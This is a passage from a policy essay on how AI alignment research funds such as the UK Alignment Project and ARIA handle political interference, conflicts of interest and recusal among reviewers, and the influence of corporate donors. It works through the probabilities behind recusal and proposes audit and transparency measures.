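Governments want particular results from alignment research too. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and "maintain Britain's competitive edge". A minister who has promised to build public trust in AI would rather announce a new safety method than a proof that an existing one doesn't work. Officials know this, and may favour projects that are likely to produce good news, even if no one tells them to.

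Political control is more direct in the United States. President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, directed agencies to involve senior political appointees in grant decisions, according to Granted AI, a company that sells software to grant applicants. *Grant Slam* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that all discretionary grant agreements must also let the agency end an award immediately if it no longer supports the agency's priorities or "the national interest". A research team could therefore lose its funding even if it met every milestone.

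On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office and 41 agencies proposed a rule to put the order into binding regulations. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that political appointees would have to review discretionary awards before agencies issued them. The rule would also turn policy priorities from several 2025 executive orders into grant conditions. The government planned for it to take effect on 1 October, according to Jenner & Block's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Grant Rules*. As of 4 September it was still a proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). Granted AI reported in August that a Senate spending bill would deny the rule legal force until 11 December, but the bill had not become law.

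The democratic case for more political control is that taxpayers can vote out a president whose appointees waste money, but not a review panel. An elected government is also entitled to prefer research on AI cybersecurity to research on AI honesty. But it can do that openly when it sets the agenda, before anyone has spent months on a proposal. An appointee who rejects individual projects after scientific review has much the same power with less scrutiny, and probably knows less about the research than anyone else involved.

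The power to end grants early may do more damage than the review before an award. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an agency will end a grant for political reasons. A four-year project then has a 34% chance of losing its money before it finishes (1 − 0.9⁴). A professor who must promise a student four years of work might choose a shorter project, or avoid subjects that could become politically awkward, such as whether a product from a favoured company is safe. The risk alone could have this effect, even if the agency never cancelled a grant.

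ARIA's directors can also stop projects, but they have published a technical thesis that outsiders can use to judge their reasons. "The national interest" is a much vaguer standard. Written outside reviews offer some protection against a political rejection, but the NSF weakened that protection in December 2025 by requiring fewer reviews.

### What recusal costs

Recusal is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest in a single decision. It works well when conflicts are rare, but they are unlikely to be rare in alignment. Suppose each expert on a panel of nine has a stake in 20% of the proposals, such as a friend on the team, a shared employer or a competing project. If these ties are independent, the chance that nobody on the panel has a stake in a given proposal is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so about 87% of proposals would involve at least one conflict.

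The table shows how the problem grows with the number of ties. The last column gives the share of proposals for which four or more members would have to withdraw, leaving five or fewer to decide.

| Share of proposals in which each member has a stake | Proposals with at least one conflict | Average number of members who withdraw | Proposals left with five or fewer members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 0.45 | Less than 0.1% |
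| 10% | 61% | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 87% | 1.8 | 8.6% |
| 30% | 96% | 2.7 | 27% |

If each panel member had a stake in 20% of 101 shortlisted proposals, at least one member would have a conflict on about 87 proposals, but an average of seven members could still vote on each proposal. About nine proposals would have five or fewer eligible voters. This is awkward but manageable, particularly if the fund needs only three people to read each proposal closely, because it could nearly always find three without a stake.

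However, ties in a small field are not independent. Most of the nine reviewers might have worked with the same few well-known groups. In the extreme case, all nine would have a stake in the same 20% of proposals, which would come from those groups. The other 80% would raise no conflict, but the fund would need a reserve panel from neighbouring subjects to judge the 20%, because none of the nine could.

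Recusal also tends to remove the people who know most. If three of a panel's nine members understand AI control, and each independently has an even chance of a tie to a particular control proposal, all three will have to leave one time in eight. The remaining six could judge the statistics but might not notice that another team had already run the experiment. A fund can reduce this loss by letting conflicted experts answer factual questions in writing before they leave the discussion, with their names attached so the other members know who wrote each answer.

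Li's findings at the NIH are a reason to define conflicts of interest narrowly. If citing an applicant's work counts as a conflict, the share of judges with one could easily be 30% or more. Limiting the definition to money, close collaboration, a shared employer or a past supervisor might bring that nearer 10%, and hardly any proposal would run short of judges.

A panellist who withdraws from judging a friend's proposal can still help it by marking down its rivals, because proposals compete for the same money. If one of nine panellists scores a rival three points lower than it deserves on a ten-point scale, the rival's average falls by a third of a point, which is enough to change the order near the cut-off. The fund should check whether a conflicted panellist scored close rivals much lower than the other panellists did. A panellist with a large stake in one proposal, such as a salary that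 depends on it, should sit out the whole round.

### Making the safeguards work

British experience suggests that public bodies can have rules on conflicts of interest without following them. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, surveyed 35 public bodies in 2024 and studied six in detail. Spotlight on Corruption's *NAO reveals woeful conflicts of interest management undermining government objectivity* (2024), a campaign group's summary, reports that only five of the 35 required declarations from all their officials, and only one of those five could show that everybody had complied. Only one of the 35 could show that it checked whether people were following the measures for managing their conflicts. The auditors found breaches of the rules in the case studies but no sanctions.

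The auditors studied six bodies in detail, but not ARIA or the department that runs the AI Security Institute, so the alignment funds may do better. Still, the findings are a good reason to expect more from a fund than "we will consider conflicts of interest". It should also record who declared what, who withdrew, and who checked that they did.

Most of that record could be public. The Alignment Project could list each adviser's company posts, board seats and grants beside their university title, and say that advisers take no part in awards. After each round, it could publish the panel members' names and the number of recusals, without saying who read which proposal. Reviewers who fear angry applicants might object to this, so the fund could instead publish a single list of everyone who served over two or three rounds.

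Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom of information law because the government wanted to spare a small organisation the paperwork. ARIA therefore has no duty under that law to tell journalists, or anyone else, whether a director withdrew from a decision. The law does cover the government department that the AI Security Institute belongs to, so a persistent applicant might obtain some of the Alignment Project's records, with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. Because of its exemption, ARIA should publish more voluntarily, beginning with the number of recusals in each programme.

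Using overseas reviewers is an easy way to guard against local favouritism. The Alignment Project's Canadian partner is paying for four Canadian projects, and Brooks lists three of the four lead researchers as holders of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which CIFAR itself awards. This overlap is unsurprising, because the chairs go to prominent AI researchers and a national funder normally supports its own country's scientists. Still, the coalition's public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia could review one another's applicants, since a reviewer in one country has little reason to please a university in another.

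Recruiting reviewers from other countries helps much less with the ties that worry people most. Bengio works in Montréal, Kolter in Pittsburgh and Irving in California, and all three have advised a British institute. Researchers in every country follow the same few schools of thought and use the same companies' models. A fund that wants a reviewer with no stake in debate or AI control research has to look in another discipline.

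Pooling company money makes it harder for any one donor to reward its friends. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such pool in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Leading AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. A researcher funded this way doesn't owe the grant to a single company. But pooling doesn't address the interests that developers have in common, since all of them would dislike evidence that a method they share doesn't work.

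A government could accept company money on stricter terms. Companies would pay into one pool, have no right to score proposals or approve papers, and commit money for several rounds so that they couldn't threaten to withdraw it after an embarrassing result. The government could also cap each company's share at, say, 10%. For a £27 million fund, that would limit OpenAI to £2.7 million a round, so it would need three rounds to contribute its £5.6 million.

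Some companies would give less on these terms. If the Alignment Project had lost half of the £12 million it gained in February 2026, it could have funded about 13 fewer average-sized projects. That is a substantial loss, but the remaining projects' findings would be more credible, especially any finding that a backer's model was safe. Scoring rights are easier to defend for a public research council, which has no product to protect. The coalition could keep them for its public members and withdraw them from AI companies.

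An outside auditor can check the records that a fund has to keep confidential. For example, an auditor could choose 20 of the 101 shortlisted applications at random and compare the reviewers' declarations with their publications, board seats and past grants. If ten of the 101 involved an undeclared tie, the sample would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. The National Audit Office already audits ARIA's accounts, so it would be a natural choice to check reviewers' declarations there too.

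Such an audit would catch broken rules but could easily miss capture, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Looking for capture would require examining what the fund did not pay for. Every two or three years, a government could ask a few researchers from rival schools of thought and a scientist from outside AI to read both the rejected and the successful proposals. They could check whether applicants who wanted to test the backers' own models were funded as often as equally good applicants with less sensitive subjects, and whether anyone had applied to test those models at all.
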